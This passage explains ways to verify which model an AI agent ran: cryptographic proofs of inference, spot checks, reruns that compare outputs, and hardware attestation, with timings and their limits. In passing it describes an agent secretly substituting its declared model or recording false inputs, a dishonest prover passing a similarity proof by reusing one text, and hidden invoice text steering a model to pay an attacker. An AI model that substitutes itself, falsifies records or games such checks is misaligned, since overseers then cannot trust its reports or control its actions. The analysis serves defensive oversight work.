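A proof of inference removes the need to trust the provider on this point. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then proves the calculation that led from the prompt to the output. The calculation has to be exact, but models normally use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and how many requests are processed together. Solberg therefore proves the calculation for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, this version's preferred next token matched the original's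 at 86.3% of positions. The company would have to run the whole-number version, because the proof does not cover the original.

The computation these proofs require varies enormously. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives timings for zkLLM, an older system, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives timings for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

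| System | Model and length of text | Hardware | Time to produce a proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One GPU | 92.5 s | Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | One GPU | 398 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | One GPU | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | Solberg |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | Not given | 388 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
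| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 32 processor threads | 526 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |

These times are not directly comparable because the proofs cover different things. Sable proves the whole reply, including any random choices and where it stops. By default, FlashProve proves only the next token after a passage, and it would not detect that a provider had cut a reply short. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

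Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, and checking a proof of about 140 megabytes takes 19 seconds. In August, Gopalakrishna called proofs of inference far too expensive for agents, citing a system that took about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg's figures weaken that objection for audits, since a few cents is a trivial price for settling a dispute about a payment. But the proofs are still too slow to check before every action, because an agent may call its model many times during one task.

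A spot check takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. In the design from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate results of the calculation, then reveals a small selection of them and the weights involved. Checking these takes 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The spot check is weaker evidence because it covers only part of the calculation, and it also discloses some of the model.

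Even a complete proof of inference doesn't show that an action met a policy. If hidden text in an invoice led the approved model to propose a payment to an attacker, the proof would confirm only that the approved model proposed it. Gopalakrishna describes NiyamAI, a system that tries to link proofs of inference to policy by allowing a tool call only with a proof that a separate judge model ran correctly. But the judge is a neural guardrail, so it can run correctly and still approve the wrong payment.

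### Running the model again

A verifier can also rerun the model on the recorded input and compare the result with the original output. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) uses this comparison to detect an agent that has replaced its declared model with another. Its main measure is the number of characters that match at the same position in both texts, divided by the length of the longer text.

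The method works only if a model gives similar answers each time. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly with their randomness setting at zero. On average, 53.8% of characters matched between two runs of the same model, compared with 11.4% between different models. Averages for individual models ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. The threshold that best separated same-model pairs from different-model pairs was 14.6%, so an honest run of Kimi K2.5 could easily fail. Even at that threshold, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to about 43 percentage points.

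A substitute model whose output differs noticeably on a share q of prompts passes n independent checks with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so more checks give more confidence. Fifty passes in a row rule out a share above about 9% with 99% confidence, but a substitute that differs on one prompt in 20 would still have about an 8% chance of passing all fifty.

The verifier also needs the true input. An agent under suspicion could record a false one, so in Zhou's scheme the sender signs a digest of what it sent. If the sender is another agent whose work nobody can replay, the rerun shows only that the finance agent faithfully processed an input that may be wrong.

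An ordinary rerun reveals the prompt and both outputs to the verifier. To avoid this, Zhou adds a zero-knowledge proof that two hidden texts are similar enough. Producing the proof takes 174 milliseconds for texts of 1,024 characters and 750 milliseconds for 4,096. Verifying it takes about 1.3 milliseconds. Only one chosen auditor can check the proof, so it cannot serve as evidence for anyone else, such as a court.

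Zhou compares the 174 milliseconds with about 120 seconds for BAID, a system that proves a model's entire calculation, and reports a speed-up of about 690 times. Zhou's proof is faster because it covers only a comparison of two texts, not the model's calculation. Zhou acknowledges that the proof does not show that the declared model produced the second text, and relies on a trusted replay service for that. In the printed protocol, the auditor checks the proof against only the threshold and the auditor's own key. That check does not tie either text to the agent's records, so a dishonest prover could apparently pass by using the same text twice.

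Text similarity is also a poor guide to whether two actions are the same, let alone whether either is permitted. The table applies the character measure to three invented pairs, in which account X belongs to an attacker.

| Original output | Output of the rerun | Matching characters | What a verifier should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 150 to account A | Pay 150 to account B | 95% | The payments differ |
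| Pay 150 to account A | Transfer 150 to account A | 4% | The payments are the same |
| Pay 150 to account X | Pay 150 to account X | 100% | The payments are the same, and both are forbidden |

Zhou sets the threshold for ordinary prose at 10%. At that level, the pair with different payees would pass and the pair with the same payment would fail. Comparing the tool calls' arguments instead of the text would fix both mistakes, but it would not fix the case where hidden text in an invoice misled the model, because the same text will probably mislead it again when the verifier replays the invoice.

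### Hardware attestation

Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program loaded in a protected area. The hardware computes a digest of the program as it loads, then signs the digest and a fresh number from the verifier with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The verifier checks the signature and checks that the digest matches the program it expects. A provider could use this to show that its server loaded a particular model, much as Jin and colleagues did for a guardrail.

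Attestation is much faster than a proof of inference because the hardware runs the model once and signs a short statement, instead of spending 41 to 50 times as long on a proof. Solberg and Zhou compare the two approaches but do not time attestation. Unlike a proof of inference, attestation requires the verifier to trust that the manufacturer designed the hardware correctly and kept its signing keys safe. Zhou notes that most commercial model services do not yet offer the necessary hardware.

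The same technique could support the other statements by showing that an approved replay service reran the model, which Zhou's proof assumes, or that a known program computed a payment total. Gopalakrishna uses it for the second purpose, to narrow the source-integrity gap. The hardware's statement includes a digest of the commitment, the policy and the request, and the proof depends on a digest of the hardware's statement. This prevents anyone from combining a genuine proof with a hardware statement about a different program.

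Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a simulated signing authority whose secret key anyone can work out. The test shows that the steps work together, but the simulation provides no security and no timings for real hardware. Every update to the proving program also changes its digest, so the governance team would have to approve the new version before its proofs could pass.

Attestation identifies the program but not the data it received. If the protected area has no network connection of its own, everything it reads passes through a server the company controls, and a dishonest company could remove the transfer of 150. Gopalakrishna's remedy, also untested, is for the program to open an encrypted connection to the bank from inside the protected area. The company's server could then delay or block the bank's data but not change it. The transfer of 150 would count towards the total as long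 as the program requested every payment that day from the bank.
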